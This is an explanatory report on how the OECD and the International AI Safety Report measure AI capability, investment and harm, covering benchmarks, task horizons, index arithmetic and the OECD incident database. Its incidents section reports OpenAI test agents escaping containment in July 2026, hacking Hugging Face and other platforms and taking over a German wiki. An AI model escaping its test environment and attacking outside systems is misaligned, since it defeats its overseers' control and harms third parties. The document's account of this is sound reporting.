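# How governments track AI progress and risk: the OECD.AI Observatory and the International AI Safety Report

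## Why governments measure AI, and who does it

Since 2020, governments have paid for or overseen several public projects that track what artificial intelligence (AI) can do, what harm it causes and how countries are responding. The two main ones are the AI Policy Observatory, a website of data and policy information run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the scientific evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Observatory covers all kinds of AI, while the Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, like the ones behind chatbots.

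Much of what both projects publish consists of indicators. An indicator is a measured or rated quantity that stands for something harder to observe, as an unemployment rate stands for the health of a labour market. AI indicators usually stand for capability or harm.

Governments want such numbers because they have to make decisions about a technology that few officials know well. Audrey Plonk, then the OECD's new head of digital economy policy, told VentureBeat soon after the Observatory opened that "it's easy to get scared when there's a lack of information". The Report's second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts on thin evidence may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Better measurement eases the dilemma but can't remove it, because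 some of the best evidence about a harm becomes available after it has happened.

### Three measures of AI progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI systems. HumanEval, a well-known one, consists of short programming problems. One describes a function that adds up the character codes of the capital letters in a piece of text, so that "abAB" gives 131 (65 for A plus 66 for B). A model passes a problem if its code gives the right answers, and its score is the percentage of problems it passes.

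Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. By 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that performed a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,000 years to do that much, so developers run tens of thousands of chips at once. The compute used in the largest runs had been growing about fivefold a year, and more compute has generally produced better models. But compute alone can be a misleading measure of progress, because it measures what goes into a model and developers keep learning to get more out of each operation. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than the earlier GPT-4.5, yet it does better on a range of benchmarks.

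The task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, sets out the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff estimate how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set, then fit a curve that gives an AI system's chance of success at each length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard. In the figures that Bengio and colleagues used, the best systems had a 50% horizon of just over two hours but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. These times are for human experts, and the AI system may finish much sooner.

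### Why the measurements go wrong

A benchmark saturates when the best models score so similarly that the test no longer tells them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation using the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models. Dividing this gap by its standard error, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce, gives R. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out.

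Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%. The method uses the square root of the number of questions, here 100, to stop very large tests from dominating the comparison. The standard error is then about 4 percentage points, R is about 0.5 and the index is about 0.78. If the fifth-best model had scored 82%, the index would be about 0.01. Akhtar and colleagues treat an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 language benchmarks they examined reached that level.

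That count of 29 depends on how the formula accounts for the size of the test. Changing this left only about a fifth of the benchmarks in the same band, though the ranking from most to least saturated changed little. Saturation can be a good sign, since it may mean that models have mastered the task, but the benchmark can then no longer be used to measure how fast models are improving.

Test questions also leak into training data, and a model can then score well by recalling the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents a blatant case involving ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. When given one problem from HumanEval, the model answered it and then wrote out the next four problems in the test, in order, with the official solutions and a misspelling of "example" that appears in the original. In all, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval. The paper also recalculates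 the model's scores on 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong. The model's average fell from 85 to 69, and it dropped from first to last among the four models tested.

The adjustment is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those problems without having seen them. Two of the four models lost less than two points, so leakage does not badly distort every score. But nobody can tell from a score alone whether leakage has distorted it, and Bengio and colleagues report that most developers neither track nor disclose the problem. Keeping test questions secret is the obvious remedy for leaks, but it may not keep a benchmark useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones, though they had only four private benchmarks, too few to settle much.

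Even a sound score on a fresh benchmark may be a poor predictor of how well an AI system performs in real use. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal with little supervision) wrote working code, but people had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before it was fit for a real project. In another, software developers thought AI was making them more productive, but it slowed experienced programmers down by 19% on complex tasks, which no benchmark score would have revealed. Those studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well do better.

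Task horizons are easier to grasp than percentages, but they share some of the same problems. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described METR's test as nearly saturated by March 2026. The best estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours at 50% success, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason for caution is that few long tasks have known human completion times. In January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had timed people on only five of them; the times for the rest were estimates.

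It is also unclear what a doubling of the horizon means. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This means that a straight line on the familiar chart of time horizons does not necessarily mean steady progress by other measures.

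None of this suggests that progress is slow. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's updated results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR also found weaker results on tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. It had models design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Official projects draw on this kind of evidence and have to fit it to their mandates, which set what each project covers and whom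 it serves.

### The OECD and its AI principles

The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly high-income countries, best known for economic statistics that can be compared across countries. Its members include the United States, Japan and much of Europe. China, India and Brazil are not members, but the OECD's *Members and partners* page lists them among five "Key Partners" that join its discussions and appear in its databases.

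The OECD's founding treaty, the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), gives it economic aims: growth, employment, living standards and trade. Under Article 6, it makes decisions and recommendations by mutual agreement of all members, each with one vote. A member can normally block a text by objecting, but not by abstaining. National officials and outside specialists meet in more than 300 committees and other bodies below the governing Council. A secretariat of over 3,500 people does the daily work. According to the OECD's *Organisational structure* page, members guide that work through the committees, from the planning of an analysis to its release.

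In May 2019 the members adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first standard on AI that governments had agreed among themselves. It is not legally binding, but members expect one another to do their best to carry it out. It contains five principles for trustworthy AI:

- inclusive growth and well-being
- respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values
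- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Five recommendations to governments then cover matters such as research funding and the labour market. The members changed the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the text more widely in May 2024, partly in response to generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. One addition concerns ways for people to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

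In clause 2.5(d), the members encourage "internationally comparable indicators to measure AI research, development and deployment", along with evidence of how far countries have put the principles into practice. The wording suits a body that compares economies, and it does not mention how capable AI systems are. The Observatory opened nine months later, in February 2020, to support the principles and give governments a place to share what they were doing.

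### The Bletchley Park summit

The Safety Report grew out of a summit that the British government held on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories included China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria as well as the United States.

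The Declaration is mostly about the "frontier", the most capable general-purpose models. Its signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and about systems that people might fail to control. They also committed to building a shared scientific understanding of these risks and keeping it current as capabilities grow.

According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries present agreed to support a "State of the Science" report, which became the International AI Safety Report, and Britain's science and technology department commissioned Bengio to chair the writing group. Bengio had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. An Expert Advisory Panel, with representatives from the participating countries, would advise the group. The OECD later joined the bodies that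 nominate experts to the Panel, and it supplied scenarios for the 2026 edition, so the Report and the OECD's Observatory are not fully independent.

### Three questions that official indicators answer

Benchmark scores and task horizons measure how capable AI systems are, as do the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI against human abilities. Training compute is indirect evidence of capability.

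To track how much harm AI systems do, the OECD counts AI incidents, events in which AI has caused harm, and AI hazards, events in which it plausibly could. Harm depends on use as well as capability. For example, a fraud tool that has not improved in a year can do twice the damage if twice as many criminals use it.

The Observatory offers data on investment, research and policy to show how well countries are doing, and the OECD.AI Index combines several indicators into a single score. A government can improve its standing on a measure of AI policy by adopting a new national strategy, without any AI system becoming more capable.

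The capability indicators are therefore the best guide to when much more capable AI will arrive, since only they bear on it directly. Some country data helps indirectly, because investment pays for the chips that supply training compute. Incident counts and policy rankings are of very little use for this purpose, however carefully the OECD compiles them.

The main projects appeared in this order:

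- **February 2020:** the OECD launches the AI Policy Observatory.
- **November 2023:** governments at Bletchley Park back a scientific report on frontier AI.
- **November 2023:** the OECD opens its AI Incidents Monitor.
- **May 2024:** Bengio's group publishes an interim version of the Safety Report.
- **January 2025:** the first full *International AI Safety Report* appears.
- **June 2025:** the OECD publishes its AI Capability Indicators.
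- **August 2025:** the United Nations General Assembly establishes the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.
- **October and November 2025:** the Safety Report team issues two short updates.
- **February 2026:** the second Safety Report appears, with OECD scenarios for AI in 2030.

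## Country data and the OECD.AI Index

The OECD launched its AI Policy Observatory, usually called OECD.AI, on 26 and 27 February 2020, at the first meeting of a new network of AI experts. According to the OECD's account of the launch, Makiko Yamada, a vice-minister in Japan's communications ministry, welcomed it because officials who discuss policy need to cite comparable material from other countries. Michael Schoenstein, a German official, said that without a shared understanding of AI, "we don't know what we are measuring", a problem the project has never fully solved.

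The site had four parts: the OECD's AI principles, material sorted by policy area (health, education, tax and so on), charts of trends and data, and a database of national AI policies. The European Commission worked with the OECD on the database. The Commission's Joint Research Centre, which ran its own monitoring project, AI Watch, also published a joint review of European countries' AI strategies with the OECD in 2021. The database now covers more than 80 jurisdictions. Governments supply much of its content, so it is more reliable as a record of what they have announced than as a guide to whether the policies work.

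Around the time of the launch, a group of OECD countries asked the organisation to host the secretariat of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a coalition that wanted AI to develop in line with human rights and democratic values. In July 2024 the OECD and GPAI merged their work on AI. The OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page describes the result as an integrated partnership under the GPAI name. Its members include countries outside the OECD, such as India and Brazil, but not China.

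### Where the live data comes from

The charts are the part of the Observatory that comes closest to measuring AI, but the OECD collects very little of the data behind them. Outside organisations, which the OECD calls partners, supply the rest. The AI Lab of the Jožef Stefan Institute, a research institute in Slovenia, developed the original charts from the partners' data. The OECD's *Trends & data overview* explains that the OECD relies on partners because policymakers need current figures while experts are still working towards an agreed way to quantify AI. This arrangement causes some inconsistency, and the OECD warns that the charts may not match its own research.

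The table compares the partners in the OECD's original methodological note, from about 2021, with those on the OECD's list in November 2026.

| Subject | Partners around 2021 | Partners in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Microsoft Academic Graph, Scopus | OpenAlex, Scopus |
| Skills and hiring | LinkedIn | LinkedIn |
| Job adverts | Adzuna | none |
| Software projects | GitHub | GitHub |
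| Venture capital | Preqin | Preqin |
| Courses | Coursera | Studyportals |
| News | Event Registry | Event Registry |
| Web searches | Google Trends | Google Trends |
| AI models and their use | none | Hugging Face, AIKoD, Artificial Analysis, OpenRouter |
| Computing capacity | none | Oxford Innovation |

For most of these sources, someone has to decide which items are about AI and which country each one belongs to. Neither decision is obvious, and both can substantially change the results.

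### How the OECD counts a research paper

Software tags each paper with topics from a large classification of research fields. The OECD counts it as an AI paper if one of those topics falls under "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". This leaves out papers on computer vision or speech recognition that have neither label, so the OECD regards its totals as conservative.

The OECD then assigns the paper to countries by its authors' institutions. It divides the paper equally among the authors, giving 4/6 to the United States, 1/6 to China and 1/6 to France, so that the paper counts only once in the world total. For its charts of international collaboration, the OECD instead gives each pair of countries one joint paper, however many authors each country had.

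The OECD has information on authors' institutions for only about 51% of AI papers, so its figures on collaboration may be too low. Under the original rules, a multinational's papers go to the country where it has its headquarters, so a paper from the London laboratory of an American company counts as American. This is useful for finding out which country's companies control the research, but misleading about where the researchers are.

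Microsoft shut down its Academic Graph at the end of 2021, and the OECD moved to OpenAlex, an open database of more than 245 million publications. According to its *OpenAlex* note, the OECD kept its rules for recognising AI papers and dividing them among countries. The note also repeats the 51% figure for authors' institutions. It seems more likely that the OECD carried this figure over than that both databases have exactly the same gap.

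The change of source did affect how the OECD rates the quality of papers. Microsoft had ranked each paper by its place in the whole network of research, so that a citation from an influential paper counted for more than one from an obscure paper. The OECD saw this as an advantage, because authors can inflate a plain citation count fairly easily. After the switch it went back to plain citations, adjusted for age:

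quality score = citations ÷ (next year − year of publication)

A paper with a score of 0.828 or less is low quality, one with a score above 0.946 is high quality, and anything in between is medium. These thresholds are so close together that, if the formula is applied as written in 2026, no paper from 2022 or later can score as medium. For example, the formula divides a 2022 paper's citations by five, so four citations give a score of 0.8, which is low, and five give 1.0, which is high. A paper from 2026 goes from low to high with its first citation.

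OpenAlex supplied less data in 2024. The OECD attributes this mostly to one-off changes in how OpenAlex processed and classified its records, along with temporary gaps in supply, and expects no lasting loss of coverage. But someone looking only at the charts could have mistaken the drop for a slowdown in research.

Scopus, the publisher Elsevier's database, offers a partial check because it finds AI papers by keyword instead. Some of the OECD's example keywords, such as "cohen-grossberg neural networks", date from a much earlier period of AI research, and a search built around them could miss recent work.

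### Skills, job adverts and software

LinkedIn members list their own skills. For each occupation, LinkedIn finds the 50 most characteristic skills, giving less weight to skills common to every occupation, and counts how many it classifies as AI skills. If four of the top 50 skills for engineers are AI skills, "AI skill penetration" among engineers is 8%. LinkedIn then compares each country with an average, such as the OECD average, across the occupations they share. A result of 1.5 means AI skills are 1.5 times as frequent in that country as in the comparison group.

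India had the highest relative score in all five industries compared in the OECD's original note. The OECD normally leaves out countries where LinkedIn covers less than 40% of the workforce, but it made exceptions for China, Germany and India because of their importance to the world economy. Indians with LinkedIn profiles are unlikely to be typical of Indian workers. LinkedIn also counts "data structures" as an AI skill, although most programmers learn it whether or not they work on AI. India's lead may therefore owe more to the size of its software industry than to any unusual strength in AI.

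LinkedIn also supplies a hiring rate, which the OECD compares with each country's average for 2016. A figure of 3.5 for Brazil in 2020 would mean that AI hiring was 3.5 times as high as in 2016. Because the figure measures growth, a country that had almost no AI hiring in 2016 can easily score higher than the United States.

Job adverts gave a more direct view of what employers wanted. The OECD processed about 125,000 a week from Adzuna, a job search engine, covering 16 countries. Software matched each advert to as many as ten Wikipedia entries representing skills. Because Wikipedia links its entries across languages, the OECD could compare an advert in Polish with one in Portuguese. Other software then sorted the skills into 16 categories, including AI. The data covered only IT occupations, so they excluded, for example, a hospital's advert for a radiologist with experience of AI tools.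 Adzuna is no longer a partner, and the Observatory has no replacement for it.

For software, GitHub gave the OECD a list of more than 500,000 public AI projects, which GitHub identified by topic labels that the projects' owners had confirmed. The OECD dates each project by its creation date but can count only those that still exist at the time of counting, so the totals for past years shrink when owners delete old projects.

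The Google Trends charts are the easiest to misread. The OECD presents one of them as a way to compare interest in AI topics between countries, but warns in the same note that such comparisons are not valid. Google sets each country's peak to 100, so scores of 100 in both Norway and India mean only that searches for the topic were at their peak in each country.

### Venture capital

Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in exchange for shares. It is easier to measure than skills, but the OECD still has to do a fair amount of estimating. Its data comes from Preqin, which tracks private investment. In the original note, the OECD explains how it handled about 170,000 deals from 2012 to 2020.

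The OECD counts a start-up as an AI firm if it develops AI systems or sells products that rely significantly on them. Preqin's staff had already labelled the firms that accounted for 84% of the money in the AI total. The OECD labelled another 2% by hand and found the remaining 14% by searching company descriptions for terms such as "deep learning" or "autonomous vehicles". It then removed mergers and sales of shares between investors, which bring a start-up no new money, leaving 20,549 deals.

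Preqin lacked the amount invested for 18% of deals involving American start-ups and 63% of those involving Chinese ones. Where possible, the OECD filled these gaps with the median for deals in the same country, year and funding stage. If three such deals raised $2 million, $5 million and $40 million, a fourth of unknown size would count as $5 million. These estimates raised the Chinese total by 11% and the American total by 5%. The median is a sensible guess for an ordinary deal, but it would greatly understate a very large undisclosed investment in China.

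The OECD also estimates where the money comes from. Preqin does not record how much each investor in a deal contributed, so the OECD splits the amount equally. A $90 million deal with two American investors and one Japanese investor counts as $60 million from the United States and $30 million from Japan, even if the Japanese investor put in most of the money.

The OECD has since extended the series to 2025 in a policy brief. OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann gave the latest figures in a speech at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*, AI firms were receiving 61% of the world's venture capital, or $259 billion, up from 30% three years earlier. American firms had 75% of the AI deals.

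The rise is too large to dismiss, but part of it may come from labelling. As more start-ups describe themselves as AI companies, a search of company descriptions will find more of them, even if their products have changed little. Venture capital figures also exclude what large companies spend from their own funds. In the same speech, Cormann spoke of hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in AI infrastructure in 2026 alone, much of which would not appear in Preqin's data.

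Wider investment totals are even harder to compare. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* explains that published figures may record actual spending, loose commitments, budget allocations or political plans spanning several years. Some cover only research and development, while others include military AI. In September 2025 the OECD and the European Commission published a common framework for measuring AI spending in the European Union, which should at least make the European figures consistent with one another.

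### Computing capacity

The OECD's country data is thinnest on computing power, which much of this investment buys. In its 2023 blueprint for national computing capacity, the OECD warned that many countries had written AI strategies without assessing whether they had enough computing power to carry them out.

A country's computing capacity is hard to measure partly because it can be defined in several ways. A French company can rent chips in Sweden, and an American company can own a data centre in France. "French capacity" could therefore mean the chips in France, the chips French companies control, or the chips people in France can use. A minister worried about dependence on foreign suppliers would care a great deal which of these the OECD had counted.

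In October 2025 the OECD called on policymakers and industry to measure and map AI computing infrastructure so that countries could judge how ready they were. The method it published that month focuses on public cloud services, which rent out AI chips over the internet. Cloud companies advertise which services they offer in each place, so researchers can map them without confidential data. But the companies do not generally publish how many chips each site holds. A count of public cloud services also misses the chips that AI developers keep for their own use, and the most advanced models are trained largely on those.

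The Observatory has also tracked research papers about computing, using search terms as broad as "computer graphics" and "cloud computing". This measures academic interest, so a country could score well with hardly any AI chips.

### How the OECD.AI Index works

The OECD (2026) published the OECD.AI Index on 19 February 2026. It is a composite index, a single score made by rescaling, weighting and combining several indicators. Some of its 28 indicators come from the Observatory's existing data and others are new. Together they measure how far governments have carried out the five policy recommendations in the OECD's 2019 text on AI, which the OECD lists as:

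- investing in AI research and development
- fostering an inclusive environment for AI, with the data and infrastructure it needs
- shaping governance and policy for AI
- building people's skills and preparing for changes in the labour market
- international co-operation for trustworthy AI

The OECD originally planned a broader index. Its earlier project page, *AI Index*, described one that would cover all aspects of the OECD's AI principles and as many countries as possible, include the environmental effects of AI, and be ready for a 2024 review of the principles. The finished Index came out nearly two years after members revised the principles and covers only OECD members. It also concentrates on the five recommendations to governments, so it does not directly measure whether a country's AI systems are fair, transparent or safe.

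An expert group met eight times over two years to develop the Index, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Its members included government delegates, statisticians and researchers from Stanford University and the Joint Research Centre. In the technical paper, the OECD (2026) describes four main steps after collecting the data: estimating missing values, rescaling the indicators, weighting them and combining the results.

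This example shows the arithmetic for an invented country, A. It uses the simplest common version of each step, which may differ from the OECD's choices.

Rescaling puts indicators with different units on one scale, usually from 0 to 1. Suppose country A publishes 250 AI papers per million people, the lowest figure for any country is 50 and the highest is 450. Then:

rescaled value = (A's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value) = (250 − 50) ÷ (450 − 50) = 0.5

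Suppose research and development has one other indicator, venture capital, and country A has no figure for it. The analysts use data from similar countries to estimate a rescaled value of 0.3. The score for research and development is the average of 0.5 and 0.3, which is 0.4.

Country A's scores in the other four policy areas are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, in the order of the list above. If S₁ to S₅ are the five scores and w₁ to w₅ are their weights, which add up to 1, then:

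index score = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + w₄S₄ + w₅S₅

With equal weights of 0.2, country A's index score is 0.60. Country B scores 0.61 in every area, so its index score is 0.61 whatever the weights. The table shows the effect of changing one choice at a time. The geometric mean in the last row is the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together. A very low score in one area, such as country A's 0.2 for international co-operation, lowers it sharply.

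| Method | Country A | Country B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, missing value estimated | 0.60 | 0.61 | B |
| Missing indicator left out | 0.62 | 0.61 | A |
| Double weight for the second policy area | 0.65 | 0.61 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.53 | 0.61 | B |

All four methods are defensible. Sensitivity tests repeat the calculation with different methods to see how much the results change, and a lead as small as B's in the first row would not persist across them. The OECD calculated its Index for 2023 and 2024 and tested it for robustness and sensitivity. It found large differences between countries and between the parts of the Index, according to a summary by Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts, *ОЕСР* (2026). Large differences are more likely than small ones to remain when the method changes.

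Rescaling can also lower a country's score when its own performance has not changed. If country A's output stayed the same while the leading country in the example went from 450 papers per million people to 850, country A's rescaled value would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

On its page about the Index, the OECD advises readers to be careful with changes from one year to the next, because the indicators and data may change too. It also says the Index is not meant as a ranking of countries and does not provide an absolute measure of how well they have followed the recommendations. The website lets users look at each policy area and country separately, which is probably the best way to use the Index, because a government can act more easily on a finding that it is weak on skills than on an overall score of 0.60.

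### Why AI indexes disagree

Critics complain that AI indexes contradict one another, and examples are easy to find. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), from Stanford University, uses 42 indicators and ranks the United States first, followed by China and the United Kingdom. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research and advocacy group, ranks 80 countries, and its leaders are Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index*, an opinion piece in the trade publication Fierce Network, ranks the United States only tenth.

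Some of this disagreement is harmless. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) separates indexes that measure how much AI a country develops and uses from those that assess its laws, ethics and respect for rights. A country can do well on one kind and badly on the other, so there is no reason to expect Stanford's and CAIDP's indexes to agree.

The Fierce Network index is more troubling, because the same data produces quite different rankings under different weights. The United States comes tenth if the index gives equal weight to its six layers of the AI economy, third if it weights AI and computing heavily, and eleventh if it gives more weight to physical infrastructure. The index covers only 24 economies, so the gap between third and eleventh is a third of the table. The choice of weights is a judgement about what matters, and a reader who doesn't share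 it has little reason to accept the ranking.

Indexes can also distort policy. A government that wants to rank higher has a reason to spend money on whatever the index measures, and the things that are easiest to measure are not always the most useful.

The OECD bases its case for adding another index partly on its authority. On the project page, it promised a method that governments would endorse, developed with statistical bodies and experts from outside government. Its staff presented the method and results five times to the working party where member countries discuss AI. The OECD also has long experience with composite indexes. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* credits guidance that the OECD helped write in 2008 with laying the foundations for such indexes, including the need for a clear theory of what an index measures and for checks on its reliability.

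The OECD's Index has a clear and limited purpose, which is a better argument for it than its endorsement by governments. It compares countries against recommendations they have all accepted, and it uses AI-specific data wherever possible, whereas a broader index might mix in general measures of how digital an economy is. Readers therefore know what the score is supposed to represent, although the weights still involve judgement. Government endorsement may make a poor score harder for a minister to dismiss, because the minister's own officials helped to shape the method, but it does not make the score more accurate.

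That purpose also makes the Index less useful to the many people who consult AI rankings to find out whether China is catching up with the United States, because it has no score for China. The OECD hopes to extend it to other countries that have signed up to its principles and to the members of GPAI. That would add India and Brazil but not China.

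## The OECD's count of AI incidents

The OECD.AI Index scores what governments have done about AI. To track the harm that AI does, the OECD uses its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a public database that software updates every day from press reports. The OECD describes it on the site's front page as an "automated media discourse monitor", which is fair because the database measures harm only indirectly, through press coverage.

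### What counts as an incident

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
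- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event, such as a near miss, that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. A serious incident involves death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, or comparably serious damage to rights, property, communities or the environment. For example, it is a hazard if a self-driving car stops just short of a pedestrian, an incident if the car bruises the pedestrian, and a serious incident if it kills them.

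The word "indirectly" makes the definition very broad. In November 2026 the OECD listed Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs as an incident, because the airline was outsourcing work and using more AI.

Agreeing on the wording took about 20 months. OECD staff surveyed more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws, and an expert group discussed successive drafts. The group's co-chairs came from the European Commission, the White House, the US standards institute NIST and the Jožef Stefan Institute. According to the Digital Safety Research Institute, two of its researchers shared what they had learned from developing the AI Incident Database, an independent archive. National delegates considered the text at five meetings, and business groups, trade unions and civil society also commented.

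The OECD's Digital Policy Committee approved the definitions on 14 March 2024, a day after the European Parliament adopted the EU's AI Act. The OECD had deliberately kept its definition of a serious incident close to the one in the Act. But governments did not settle what "serious" means, and Perset and Aranda accept that each jurisdiction may define it differently. Two countries could therefore both use the OECD's definition and report different numbers of serious incidents for the same events.

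### How a news story becomes an entry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the first entry on it in the OECD's database is dated 21 July. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how such entries are created.

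Event Registry, a news platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". The OECD takes only the events tagged with AI concepts such as machine learning or facial recognition, which number about 1,000 a day. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

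The models then classify each article separately, and the event receives the most common classification. If an event is initially classified as an incident but the models classify two of its three articles as hazards, it becomes a hazard. The OECD's first entry on the breach, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classifies it as an incident because the malfunction led directly to a cyberattack.

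Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary from three articles in prominent outlets. It also adds labels such as the type of harm, its severity, the industry and the country. These labels don't suit every kind of harm. The severity label is mostly about physical harm, with values such as injury and death, so it doesn't help much in describing a hack. An entry from December on planned EU investigations into escaped agents lists the industry as "digital security" and the type of harm as "other".

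Finally, the software checks whether the event is already in the database. It turns each summary into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares vectors a and b:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, so the summaries are probably about the same thing. The software finds the ten closest existing entries and uses o3-mini to determine whether the new event belongs with any of them.

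The OECD adds articles to an event for only four days, and it warns that later ones are likely to appear as a separate event. The Hugging Face breach stayed in the news for much longer. Over the seven weeks after the first entry, it featured in at least seven more:

- **25 July:** *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*
- **28 July:** *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*
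- **31 July:** *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*
- **6 August:** *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face*
- **16 August:** *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*
- **19 August:** *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face*
- **6 September:** *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki and Attack on Hugging Face*

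Some of these cover new developments, but at least three describe the breach again. The software writes each summary when it adds the entry, so new facts tend to produce new entries. The 28 July entry, for example, added that the agents had breached four other platforms.

### The count in 2026

The OECD had about 18,935 entries on 12 November 2026 and about 19,660 on 6 December, an increase of 725 in 24 days, or roughly 900 a month. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards around May, 14,530 in all. The total has grown by something like 750 a month since then.

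Figures for earlier periods are less certain. Ground News' *AI Content 'Incidents' Skyrocket*, which summarizes an article that drew on the OECD's data, gives about 50 a month in early 2020, over 200 in early 2024 and nearly 500 in January 2026. If those figures cover the same kinds of entry, the monthly count rose by about 80% during 2026. Some of the growth in the total may also come from old events, because the OECD is reclassifying earlier records with its current method.

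In a talk at the AAAI conference in January, the OECD (2026) reported that incidents were a stable share of all AI-related events in the press, and its website now describes the share as falling. Growth in AI news therefore probably explains much of the rise in the incident count. But a stable or falling share doesn't show that AI is getting safer, because many more stories about AI investment would lower the share even if harm were growing.

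### What a rising count can mean

Leaving hazards aside, the number of entries depends on four things:

entries = use × harm rate × share recorded × entries per recorded event

The share recorded is the proportion of harmful events that the press reports and the OECD's software then recognises. The table starts with an invented AI product with 100 million users and shows four ways its incident count could double.

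| Case | Users (millions) | Harmful events per million users | Harmful events | Share recorded | Entries per event | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 1 | 100 |
| More harmful product | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 10% | 1 | 200 |
| More users, safer product | 250 | 8 | 2,000 | 10% | 1 | 200 |
| More press coverage or a looser classifier | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 20% | 1 | 200 |
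| More duplicates | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10% | 2 | 200 |

If a product gains enough users, total harm can double even though each user faces 20% less risk. A regulator should still care about the extra victims, but it would be a mistake to restrict the product on the grounds that it had become more dangerous.

As a worked example, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when users in the United States sought support on the subject. Nobody publishes that number, so they combined estimates of chatbot use with OpenAI's figures for the share of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (about 0.15%) and for how often its models responded badly in tests.

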